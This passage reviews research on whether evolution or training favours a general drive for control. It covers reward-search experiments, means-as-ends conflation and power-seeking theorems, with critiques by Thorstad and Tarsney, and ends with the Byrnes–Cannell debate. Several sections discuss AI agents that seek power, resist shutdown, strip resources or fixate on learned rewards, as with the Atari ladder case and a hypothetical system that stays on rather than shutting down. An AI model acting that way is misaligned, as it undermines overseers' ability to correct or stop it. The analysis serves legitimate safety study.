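Lack of knowledge can matter as much as lack of computing power. In the experiment with empty boxes, an agent that knew food would come later could have practised opening them for that reason, without liking it, but a newborn agent doesn't know this. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006), an economics paper on why evolution might build odd features into human preferences, comes to a similar conclusion. Singh and colleagues quote its claim that an agent with a full understanding of how the world works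 would do strictly better by simply maximizing its expected number of descendants. An agent without that understanding does better by valuing intermediate things such as eating and sex. Sorg illustrates this view with people who stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. Such a fear makes sense if people are bad at telling snakes apart and a mistake can kill them.

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the abstract of a seminar at Simon Fraser University, describes this arrangement as a division of information. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for us, but only the individual can find out where the food is. If evolution builds in a liking for food and individuals use local information to get it, their choice can be the best one available.

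Animals are surely bounded in all these ways, so they meet this condition for a built-in drive. Whether a neural network in training is bounded in the relevant way is a separate question. But this condition does not determine which drive is best. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent could eat worms for 0.04 points each, or carry a worm to a pond and use it to catch a fish worth 1 point. Fishing took longer to learn. For lives of roughly 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly rewarded eating worms and penalized eating fish, even though fish were worth more, because the agent would not have had time to benefit from learning to fish. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function favoured fish and strongly penalized eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait on the way to the pond. The best drive for a short-lived animal may therefore be wrong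 for a longer-lived one in the same environment.

### Evolving the reward function

These experiments tried out a list of reward functions or sampled them adaptively, rather than simulating evolution. Those methods work only when there are few features to consider. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used genetic programming, which keeps a population of small computer programs, here reward functions, and repeatedly alters and selects them. In the world with food and water, this method found a reward function that beat the best from the earlier search, partly because it was not restricted to preset values. It did slightly better again when the reward could also depend on the agent's position. Adding up to four random variables with no bearing on food slowed progress relatively little. This makes the result somewhat more plausible for real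 evolution, which also has to find useful signals among many useless ones.

Others have extended the approach to harder tasks. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work that evolved short reward formulas for simulated bodies and Atari games. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) describes a search for reward signals in the video game Pong. For the goal of keeping the ball in play, the best-performing signal rewarded the agent while the ball was between the paddles, as one would expect, but also when the ball got past the opponent, which ends the rally. There were only eight possible signals, so this is a small test.

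A reward function can also be learned by small adjustments. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) adjusts one to raise the total task reward over an agent's whole lifetime, so early exploration can be worthwhile even if its benefit comes many attempts later. The learned rewards also carried over to other kinds of agents and to environments that worked differently.

The model assumes a fixed distribution of environments, but Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) argue in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that an animal's environment includes other animals, whose behaviour also evolves. The best reward function therefore keeps changing, and evolution may never catch up with it. Abrantes and colleagues avoided this problem by giving simulated agents a fixed reward aligned with the survival and copying of the agents' genes. In two simple worlds, these agents became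 better at surviving and reproducing than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. So pursuing something close to fitness can work well when a programmer supplies a reliable signal of it. No animal has such a signal, and the comparison does not show whether rewarding a means to fitness would have worked even better.

### How general is the best reward?

The optimal reward model allows almost any reward function, so it gives no more support to a single drive for control than to a hundred separate instincts. In the experiments above, the search selected rewards for opening boxes, avoiding thirst and varying one's actions. None of these is empowerment, which the experiments did not include as a candidate.

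With the empty boxes, empowerment could even favour the wrong action. Suppose the agent is in a corner beside a closed, empty box and its moves never fail. One step later it can be on either of two neighbouring squares, or still in the corner with the box either closed or half-open. Those four outcomes amount to 2 bits. After it opens the box, it can't reach the half-open outcome until the box closes again, and the remaining three outcomes amount to only 1.58 bits. An agent that looked one step ahead and tried to keep its empowerment high would have a reason to leave the box shut. The reward function that won the search rewarded opening it, which is closer to White's effectance than to a wish to keep options open.

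Some fairly general rewards have nevertheless done well. Sorg built a world with a dark room in the middle, where the agent could not tell the squares apart. An agent rewarded only for eating worms kept entering the room because its model predicted that it would come out on the far side, and it ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward function penalized the agent for being where its model kept making wrong predictions. With that penalty, the agent took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step. Sorg moved this reward function unchanged to a world in which a fan blew the agent away from its food. There the agent scored 0.0782, compared with 0.0806 for a reward function chosen for that world and 0.0335 for a reward based on worms alone. Avoiding places it cannot model is a general drive, and it is related to control because an agent that mispredicts the effects of its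 actions cannot control them well. It still differs from a drive for empowerment, because Sorg designed his penalty to ignore pure chance, which lowers empowerment.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, compared general and specific rewards more directly, using small puzzle worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward function covered four kinds of event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing something. Twelve numbers set how much reward each event gave and how quickly the need for it returned. Metoyer trained agents on two tasks with each of 240 candidates, 120 chosen by evolutionary search and 120 at random. The winner of the evolutionary search rewarded the first pickup, the first drop and the first opening or closing in each attempt, and kept rewarding new views as the need for them returned. This is a fair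 approximation of effectance motivation, including White's requirement that the effects be new.

On a third task, which was not used in the search, agents with the evolved reward learned better than agents with the task's own reward alone, with a bonus for novelty, or with the best reward from the random search. But they solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents with a hand-made reward specifically for picking up keys and opening the locked door solved it in all 20. On one of the two original tasks, where the hand-made reward also covered general events, the evolved reward did better. This is roughly what one would expect if a general drive were useful in unfamiliar conditions and a specific instinct were better wherever it fit. However, the evolutionary search showed no clear advantage over random search on the two original tasks, so the results are better evidence about the rewards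 than about evolution's ability to find them.

### When the means crowds out the end

An agent that values a means for its own sake may stay with it and never reach the end it was supposed to serve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this in an example with only three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the means gives −1 and the goal gives M, a large number. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε on each step, so leaving takes 1/ε steps on average. The agent then reaches the means, where it can stay or move on to the goal. From the goal it always returns to the common state.

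Marklund and colleagues use M = 20 and ε = 1/15 in a diagram. With these values, an agent that always moves on spends on average 15 steps waiting, one step at the means and one at the goal. It earns 19 points every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. If its own reward function wrongly gives p points for the means instead of −1, then by that function staying at the means earns p per step, while a round trip earns (20 + p)/17 per step. Staying looks better when p is greater than 1.25, one sixteenth of the reward for the goal. The agent will then stay at the means forever, and its true score will be −1 per step, the lowest that any behaviour can produce. If the average wait is 100 steps rather than 15, p only has to exceed about 0.2.

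They also define the mistake in general terms:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

Here r is the true reward, r̂ is the reward the agent works for, and V_* is the true value function of an agent that behaves as well as possible. The positive number c and the number k only rescale and shift r̂, which does not affect the agent's preferences. β, the degree of conflation, measures how far the agent treats value as if it were reward. In the example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the means has a reward of −1, but its value is almost 17 points higher than that of the common state because the goal is only a step away. By the formula, a β of about 0.13 is enough to make the agent stay at the means forever, or about 0.06 with a wait of 100 steps. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, however small, the agent gets the worst possible score if M is large enough and ε small enough.

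They name two properties that make an environment sensitive in this way. Some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often, and other states have high value but poor reward, and the agent can visit them as often as it chooses. Their theorem applies only to the three-state example, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. They also give a real case that fits the pattern, from a 2018 study that trained AI systems to play Atari games using rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed there.

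Such a reward can come from misinterpreting people's choices. People often choose something for what it will lead to, but a common method of learning rewards assumes that they choose it for what it gives them immediately. Marklund and colleagues show that with unlimited data about choices between single steps, this method learns the value function itself, up to a constant. In their example, this complete conflation of reward and value produces the worst outcome even when M is only slightly greater than 1. They also describe a hypothetical system whose user wants it to shut down. If the system gets reward for each step towards shutting down, it may stay on to keep taking those steps.

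The two properties help explain why the liking for boxes did no such harm. A box is half-open for only one step, and the agent has to wait for it to close before opening it again. Once there is food, each opening is also a chance to eat, so the agent cannot keep opening boxes without coming close to eating. Freedom from thirst is easier to prolong, since the agent can stay by the water and keep drinking. In that case, only a small, carefully chosen penalty for thirst helped.

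Many animals can hold a territory or a high rank for a long time but get few chances to reproduce. An animal that would risk none of its control to mate could keep its position and leave no offspring. A control drive that survived in nature would therefore have to be fairly weak, or give way to other drives at the right times.

Even then, selection can adjust a drive only to the conditions present during selection. Metoyer added a free action that satisfied all of the agents' needs at once to one of the original tasks, then retrained agents on it with the evolved reward. This action had not existed during the search. The agents' success rate, averaged over training, was 83% without the action and 14% with it, which was lower than the rate for agents with no built-in drive.

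## Whether keeping options open really serves almost any goal

A general liking for control could stand in for fitness only if control usually helps. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of Omohundro and Bostrom's convergence claim for agents that always act optimally. The idea behind the proof is easiest to see at a fork in a path.

### A fork with four outcomes

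Suppose an agent must choose between two paths and can't turn back. The left path leads to one final outcome, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three others. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The four outcomes are equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies on the right three times in four. The best of n such values averages n/(n + 1), so the left path is worth 1/2 on average and the right path 3/4.

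An agent that compares all four outcomes before setting out averages 4/5, while one that always goes right and compares outcomes only at the junction averages 3/4. This habit is about as good as a cached drive can get, since the agent loses only 1/20 on average and doesn't have to look down both paths.

Turner and colleagues measure the value of a position with a quantity they call POWER, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

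$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here s is the agent's situation, R is a reward function, and D gives the probability of each reward function. V*_R is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onwards, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which was 0.9 for the rat. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns a total over an endless future into an average per step. If each final outcome at the fork gives its reward on every later step, the outcome on the left has a POWER of 1/2 and the junction on the right has a POWER of 3/4.

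### What "most goals" means

The result holds even if the amounts are not spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any four different amounts can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest on the right. Turner and colleagues count goals in this way. They take a reward function, list every way of reassigning its rewards among states, and say that "most" favour an action if at least as many reassignments favour it as oppose it.

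"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if the options in one situation include a copy of the options in another, the first situation has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. A copy is the same pattern of choices with different states. If the agent can reach each set only by choosing it now, moving towards the larger set is also optimal for most reward functions. For an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, it is enough to compare the states or cycles in which it could stay forever. Death in the video game Pac-Man is a single state with no way out, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

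The theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that can see which state it is in and always makes the best choice. Irregular randomness in the environment can also prevent the exact copy that the proofs need.

Even under these assumptions, POWER is not always worth seeking. If an agent can step from one situation to another and back, the POWER of the two can differ by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, that is a difference of at most 0.01. Options therefore matter to a patient agent mainly when a move can't be undone. Turner and colleagues also describe a small environment in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. An agent that valued POWER for its own sake would always choose the first move, even though it is a detour for most goals.

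### Fitness is a single goal

These theorems compare many goals, but natural selection has the same target in every generation. Suppose food always lies on the left at the fork. An animal that likes options will go right and go hungry every time, even though most other reward functions would have favoured going right. Selection will favour animals that go left, and a general liking for options will not spread.

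A liking for keeping options open helps the animal only if the location of the food varies. Suppose the food is sometimes on the left and otherwise at one of the three places on the right, each equally likely. The table gives the chance that an animal with a fixed habit finds it. In the third column, the animal can see from the junction where the food is, and in the last column it has to guess.

| Where the food lies | Always goes left | Always goes right, can see the food | Always goes right, has to guess |
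|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| On the left half the time | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Equally often in all four places | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Never on the left | 0% | 100% | 33% |

When food is equally likely to be in any of the four places, an animal that has to guess gains nothing from having three options instead of one. Extra options help only if the animal will later find out which one to use.

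In a stable habitat, a specific instinct should do better than a general preference for keeping options open. If food moves between generations but stays put during each animal's life, the animal can learn where it is, and the preference is useful mainly until then. The preference does best when conditions change too fast for learned habits to keep up, but the animal can still tell at the last moment what to do.

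An animal's needs can vary even if its habitat does not. Suppose food is on the left, and water, shade and a hiding place are on the right. If the animal is equally likely to need any of the four and won't know which until later, it should go right. An animal that is already thirsty will go right for the water, even if it has no preference for keeping options open.

The evolutionary argument therefore requires uncertain needs or changing surroundings, but not a variety of final goals. Most animals surely face some such uncertainty, but some face more than others. If the argument is right, a general liking for control should be stronger in species whose food and dangers shift often than in specialists with one steady source of food.

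### Many options, none of them useful

In the original fork, empowerment and POWER are both higher on the right. The left path offers one outcome, so its empowerment is 0 bits, while the junction on the right offers three, or 1.58 bits. If the left path instead leads to a fruit tree and the right to three bare caves, empowerment is still higher on the right. But if D contains only reward functions that give 1 for fruit and 0 for bare rock, POWER is 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

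Extra options also affect the two measures differently. If the outcomes have random values, going from 15 options to 255 raises POWER only from 0.94 to just under 1, because the best of 15 is already very good. Empowerment rises from 3.9 bits to 8. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore keep spending resources on new options long after they have stopped adding much to the value of the best one.

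However, POWER depends on D. If every arrangement of the world is equally likely to be rewarding under D, an agent that can fill a notebook with symbols has a great deal of POWER too. To avoid this, D has to give more weight to things that matter to the animal, and only selection could have supplied that information. An animal guided by POWER would therefore need to inherit at least a rough idea of its likely needs.

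Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment is usually measured at a single future moment. One animal might be able to choose its morning feeding ground and its night shelter separately, while another's feeding ground determines its shelter. At any one moment, both can be in the same number of places, so they have the same empowerment. The first has more POWER because it can choose both the best feeding ground and the best shelter.

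Basic POWER assumes that the agent can find the best course of action. In that sense anyone has the power to win a lottery, since some choice of ticket would win it. Turner and colleagues therefore add a second version, based on the best policy the agent actually knows. In their example, an agent can go left to two outcomes that are easy to reach, or right to three, one of which is easy to reach. Each of the other two requires finding a single action among an astronomical number of useless ones. With random rewards, basic POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. For an agent that knows only the easy outcome on the right, the right drops to 1/2, so the left is better. The second version suits animals better, but it makes the value of a position depend on what each animal has learned.

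### Choosers that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents choose perfectly. It calls a decision-making method retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, an agent that maximizes value chooses death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Each setting that leads to death therefore corresponds to two that lead to fruit.

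The general theorem concerns a chooser that n different swaps can redirect from set A to set B. If no two swaps produce the same new setting, the chooser will prefer B to A under at least n times as many settings as it prefers A to B. At the fork, n is 3.

A retargetable chooser need not maximize anything. One that picks an outcome at random will get fruit two times in three. But a "stubborn" chooser that always picks death is not retargetable, and neither is a learner too weak to reach the larger set. The game *Montezuma's Revenge* has a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If a capable learner stays for the key because it earns more, swapping the two rewards will send it out for the sword. The learning method DQN never leaves the first room, so swapping the rewards can't redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and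 will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

The theorem also depends on what the rewards are assigned to. Suppose the character in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it climbs down a ladder, one of its five actions. Most ways of assigning rewards to immediate actions make it do something else and die, but most ways of assigning them to final outcomes make it climb down, because a living character can reach far more outcomes. A preference for survival therefore appears only in an agent that responds to distant consequences.

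### Whether a count of goals predicts anything

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that their theorems give little support to this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The claim that an agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity goes further still.

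He also describes a problem he calls Dreamland, in which a large network of states replaces the single shutdown state. In each of these states the agent does nothing but count sheep, and it can move freely within the network but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If that is right, adding such a network is an easy way to make agents harmless. One could object that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, but this concedes that the number of states is not what matters, and then it also matters little that shutdown is a single state. The objection seems the more natural reply, and it applies equally to the three bare caves. The number of options matters only if they differ in some way the agent cares about.

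Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. A man who meets an old lady could help her across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging his values among these acts would favour a crime, but this is no reason to expect him to commit one. The number of rearrangements that favour crime would matter only if he could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also argues that the theorems leave out the designers of AI systems, who choose rewards with some care. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

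Thorstad's objection applies to evolution if the food always lies on the left, because rearrangements that never happen have no effect on selection. In a changing habitat, though, the food does turn up in different places, so the count of rearrangements reflects what happens to animals. The evolutionary argument can therefore survive the objection in some habitats, but the argument about machines still needs a reason to think that their goals vary in the same way.

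An older theorem, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares in 2015, doesn't rely on counting goals. As Thorstad explains it, they divided a model universe into regions and let an agent move resources between them. If the agent doesn't care about a region and can take more out of it than it puts in, its best plan strips that region of its resources whenever they are useful elsewhere. If it cares about the region up to some limit, it will still do this when the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. Thorstad replies that nothing in the model gives the human region a low weight. With a high enough weight, the agent would move resources into it. The theorem explains why resources that can serve many purposes are so widely useful, but how far an agent will go to get them depends on what else it values.

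### Ranking positions without knowing the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts some of these criticisms but thinks the convergence claim contains some truth. He models an agent whose goals we know nothing about by drawing its values from a probability distribution. The distribution treats all outcomes alike and rules out no set of values, except that the agent almost never finds every outcome equally good. He measures the agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives the probability of each final outcome.

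An agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every lottery another position offers and some extra ones. It is almost certain to choose that position if the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller in every direction. Tarsney uses these results to explain why most agents would value survival and free information. A living agent can usually choose to do nothing, which leads to much the same outcomes as being dead, and an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

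This helps the evolutionary argument too, because added options do no harm to an agent with a fixed goal. If the path on the right also led to the food on the left, an animal that liked options would never go hungry because of that preference. But as Tarsney says, most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. A second entrance to a burrow is an extra way out, but it takes time to dig and may let a predator in.

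When neither position offers all the options of the other, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what such agents will tend to choose. The proof holds for three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three a chance of 1/3 each. The other position lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the other three 1/6 each.

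| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney calls agents of the first kind "easy to please" and those of the second "hard to please". An animal in a rich forest with one dangerous valley is like the first kind, and an animal in a desert with one water hole is like the second. No single ranking of positions by how much control they give would suit both animals. Klyubin and colleagues hoped for a measure that could be defined the same way for every way of life. This result suggests that any such measure will sometimes mislead an agent that relies on it, though it may still be right often enough to be useful.

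Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain almost complete power. An agent that can bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty can get close to the best result by any standard, so most agents would want that power unless gaining it required large sacrifices or their prospects were already very good. He thinks this might apply to AI systems with superhuman abilities. He expects convergence to predict much less about agents with many rivals, when seeking power is risky and closes off other good options, as in the world where animals evolved.

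### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what happens once training has ruled out some goals. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end. The training-compatible goal set, as Krakovna and Kramar define it, contains every reward function that fits an agent's behaviour in training. They assume that training picks one of these at random, with equal chances.

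The agent then enters a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. Training did not constrain the rewards in these new states, so swapping them gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If a goal makes shutting down optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit repeatedly makes carrying on optimal, because the agent can collect the larger reward many times. If there are n such states, at least n goals make carrying on optimal for each one that makes shutting down optimal, a share of at least n/(n + 1). This minimum is 3/4 with three such states, as at the fork, and 99% with 99.

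The proof also requires that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that it learns a goal at all. But the hardest assumption to accept is that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. Turner, whose theorem Krakovna and Kramar extended, objected to it by citing a network that learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. A random goal that fitted this training could place its reward anywhere in a new maze, and very few such goals would favour the cheese or the corner. Yet in new mazes the network tended to head for the top right and look for cheese there. Turner explains this by arguing that training strengthens motives linked to whatever usually accompanied the reward.

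Krakovna agreed that learning a goal from the set is a strong assumption, but replied that the theorem predicts a tendency most of these goals share, not which goal the network will learn. She also expected that power would serve most of the motives Turner had in mind. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because the share of n/(n + 1) applies to the whole set of goals, and training may reach only a small and unusual part of it.

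Turner has since said that he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on the power-seeking theorems. He warns that treating reward functions as an agent's goals makes people worse at reasoning about trained systems. He also now agrees with a critic who told him that optimal behaviour was the wrong thing to study. The critic pointed out that a human with the best possible brain for reproduction would probably be born with vast knowledge, and that we learn nothing from that about how people actually behave. Turner still thinks the result about retargetable choosers might apply to real systems, since it does not require them to be optimal. He also argues separately that training could make power an end in itself.

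## The rival accounts: specific instincts and learned value

Keeping options open may often have helped animals survive without their evolving a general liking for it. A kitten that pounces on a ball of wool may simply have an instinct to pounce. A rat that presses a lever may do so only because pressing levers has brought it food. If such instincts or learning account for most of what White described, a general drive for control has little left to explain.

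The case for specific instincts is clearest in the comments under Jacob Cannell's essay, where Cannell, who traces most human motives to empowerment, argued with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also writes about the brain.

### Innate, learned or worked out

Byrnes gives three possible explanations for any behaviour that most people share and that increases their empowerment. They may have an innate drive to do it, as with sex or breathing. They may have learned from experience that it leads to good things, as with checking the weather forecast before going out. Or they may have worked out its benefits by reasoning or learned of them from other people, as when people who have never been in prison try to stay out of it. Byrnes and Cannell agree that all three kinds of behaviour exist. But Byrnes thinks the desire for status and the enjoyment of play are innate, while Cannell thinks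 people mostly learn them under the influence of one general drive.

Byrnes suggests five kinds of evidence that could settle such cases:

- Some animals are too young or too simple to have worked anything out. Baby mice that have never seen a bird run away from the first one that comes at them.
- Some benefits arrive too late for trial and error. An animal cannot learn from a result that it won't see for years.
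- Some behaviours are heritable. If people wanted something only because it is useful, their genes should make little difference to how much they want it.
- Some behaviours continue where they bring no power. People get angry at fictional characters and at objects.
- Some behaviours come with involuntary reactions or depend on old parts of the brain. People everywhere laugh when they are having fun, and rats without a cerebral cortex still play with each other.

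The fourth kind is closest to the definition of a control drive, which persists when control serves no goal. Byrnes admits that it is not conclusive. An animal may have learned that something usually helps without learning the exceptions.

### Bats, babies and lock picks

Byrnes's main objection to a general drive is that an animal often cannot tell what will increase its power. Suppose Byrnes is deciding in the morning whether to pocket a set of lock picks. They might get him through a locked door, but they take up room, and a police officer who found them might arrest him. They are perhaps worth carrying in a city but probably not on a remote mountain, so the answer depends on where he will be in the afternoon. He can guess where that is, but a newborn animal can't guess what its adult life will require.

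Byrnes applies this to bats. Flapping their arms does nothing useful for newborn bats or humans, yet he says bat pups flap constantly and human babies never do. He concludes that bats have an innate drive to flap, and that human babies have similar drives to grasp, stand and walk. He had not checked whether pups raised away from other bats also flap, so the pups might instead be copying other bats.

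Cannell replies that an agent always estimates its empowerment from what it currently knows. A newborn's estimates concern skills such as steadying its limbs and making sounds, so it needs no knowledge of adult life. He thinks bats and babies move differently mainly because a bat has long arms built for flapping, while a baby has short ones that can only flail. He also points to simulated agents that learned to balance poles and walk on two legs just by trying to maximize their options. He allows that bats may inherit wiring for a rough flap, which the general drive then improves.

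This reply explains why a pup would move its wings, but it explains less convincingly why the pup repeats one movement so often. Byrnes points out that even when an action does increase an animal's power, a general drive can motivate it only if the animal has some reason to expect that result. A pup can feel its wings move when it flaps, but also when it stretches, folds or shakes them. A drive for empowerment would favour a varied set of movements that the pup can tell apart, and would give it no reason to single out the one that will matter in a month's time.

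Byrnes also asks Cannell to imagine two learning programs with identical bodies. One has only a general reward for empowerment, and the other also has rewards for a few skills that suit its body, such as standing. The second program should learn faster and more reliably, so natural selection would tend to favor the extra rewards. Metoyer's results in puzzle worlds support this, since a reward made for keys and doors worked far more reliably on the new task than the general one.

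Cannell answers that humans clearly learn to stand and walk, and that this takes them longer than a rat's whole life. That is an exaggeration, since most children walk at about one year and rats usually live for two or three, but a year is still slow for a skill with a dedicated instinct. Byrnes counters that newborns make stepping movements long before their muscles and brains are ready for walking. Cannell also argues that the brainstem has no room for a separate reward for everything a person can learn. Byrnes replies that he only meant a limited number of movements typical of the species, not skills like ballet or touch-typing.

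By this stage, Byrnes and Cannell disagree mainly about how much of behaviour empowerment explains. Byrnes worries that one of them is insisting it explains more than 0% and the other that it explains less than 100%. Cannell thinks the proportion varies between species. He estimates that a human brain uses about 10²⁵ operations for learning and a cat's about 10²¹, so he expects humans to rely much less on inborn knowledge. If he is right, the fact that rats still play without a cortex is weak evidence about people.

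### Play-fighting and status

Cannell's young dog and young cat invented a chasing game in which the dog tries to tackle the cat and the cat tries to reach the couch or the table. At first the cat was about as likely as the dog to attack, but it lost nearly every wrestling match and began to run instead. Cannell thinks the cat came to dislike being pinned because a pinned cat has almost no options, and then came to dislike whatever led to being pinned. One general drive explains this more simply than a separate instinct for each way of being trapped.

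Byrnes accepts that this may explain why the cat runs once the game has started, but he asks why the animals start it. They aren't competing for anything, and they could lie on the couch and ignore each other. Young animals play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight, and the practice may not help them until they are adults, so they can't have learned its value by trial and error. They also signal that the fight is play, as a dog does when it bows with its front legs down. Cannell concedes that a drive for empowerment does not explain why both animals hold back their teeth and claws, and attributes that to something like empathy.

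Byrnes's account seems stronger here. A general drive could still prompt some games, because affecting another animal is interesting. But it would not produce standard signals or restrained bites, and once evolution has supplied those, an instinct to start the game is a small addition.

It is less clear whether the desire for status is innate or learned. Byrnes believes that differences in how much people care about status depend partly on genes and little on family upbringing, and have little to do with intelligence. If people sought status only because it helps with almost any goal, he argues, genes should not matter so much. Cannell thinks children learn to want status. In his account, a child discovers that its parents' beliefs and moods decide much of what happens to it, and tries to influence them just as it earlier tried to control its own limbs. Genes can still produce differences,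 he thinks, by setting how strongly a child wants knowledge relative to having options, and at what ages.

Heritability therefore can't show which account is right. A gene that strengthened a general drive for control would make a person want status more, and so would a gene that strengthened only an instinct for status. But on Cannell's account, people who inherit a strong desire for status should also tend to want more control over things unrelated to rank, such as machines or their daily timetable. If the desire for status is a separate instinct, there is no particular reason to expect this.

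### How a lever acquires value

The other rival account does not require an inborn liking for control. It relies on conditioned reinforcement, which Hull called secondary reinforcement. Reinforcement learning describes how this works one step at a time. A model-free learner keeps a cached value for each situation but no record of what follows it.

Suppose that when a rat presses a lever, a light comes on, a feeder clicks and a pellet drops. Eating earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns any. As before, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. After each step the rat updates the value V of the situation it has just left:

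$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,\big[\,0.9\,(r' + V') - V\,\big]$$

Here r′ is the reward it received on the step and V′ is the stored value of the situation it has reached. The learning rate α, which is 0.5 in this example, sets how far V moves towards the new evidence. All values start at 0. Once they have settled, the feeder runs out of food, but the light and the click continue.

| Trial | Lever | Light | Click |
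|---|---|---|---|
| With food, 1st | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| With food, 2nd | 0 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| With food, 3rd | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| With food, 5th | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| With food, after many | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Without food, 1st | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Without food, 3rd | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Without food, 5th | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Without food, 10th | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Value spreads backwards by one event per trial. The click gains value first because food follows it directly, then the light gains value from the click, and on the third trial the lever gains value from the light. When the food is removed, they lose value in the same order. The lever keeps its full value for two trials after the food is gone, so an observer who stopped watching then might think the rat liked levers for their own sake.

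Now suppose the rat also has an inborn reward of 0.2 for making the light come on. With food, the lever's value settles at 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.81), or about 0.91. Without food, it falls, but only to 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and stays there however long the rat keeps pressing.

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that learned motives could also last. In 1937 he proposed that a motive can become independent of the need that first produced it, which he called functional autonomy. For example, a man goes to sea to earn a living, later makes his fortune on land, and still longs for the sea. In the rat's case, the lever's learned value cannot become independent because each unrewarded press lowers it, so something else would have to sustain the motive. The sailor may have found other rewards at sea, such as skill or company, or his longing may last because he never goes back and so is never disappointed.

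This last possibility makes it harder to test for a control drive. A cached value changes only when the animal acts on it and sees the result. Someone who keeps a spare key to a house she never visits gets no evidence about whether the key is still worth having. Much control is also held in reserve and rarely used, so a learned liking for it could last for years even if control were no longer useful.

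### How to tell the accounts apart

The accounts make different predictions about how an animal will behave before control has ever brought it a reward, after control stops bringing rewards, and when it meets a kind of control its ancestors never had. Curiosity needs a separate row because a curious animal also handles levers and latches, but may lose interest once it has learned how they work.

| Account | Before control has paid | After it stops paying | A new kind of control |
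|---|---|---|---|
| General inborn drive | Wants it | Still wants it | Wants it |
| Specific instincts | Wants the kinds that mattered to its ancestors | Still wants those | No interest, unless it resembles an old kind |
| Learned value | No interest | Interest fades | No interest, unless it pays or resembles something that has paid |
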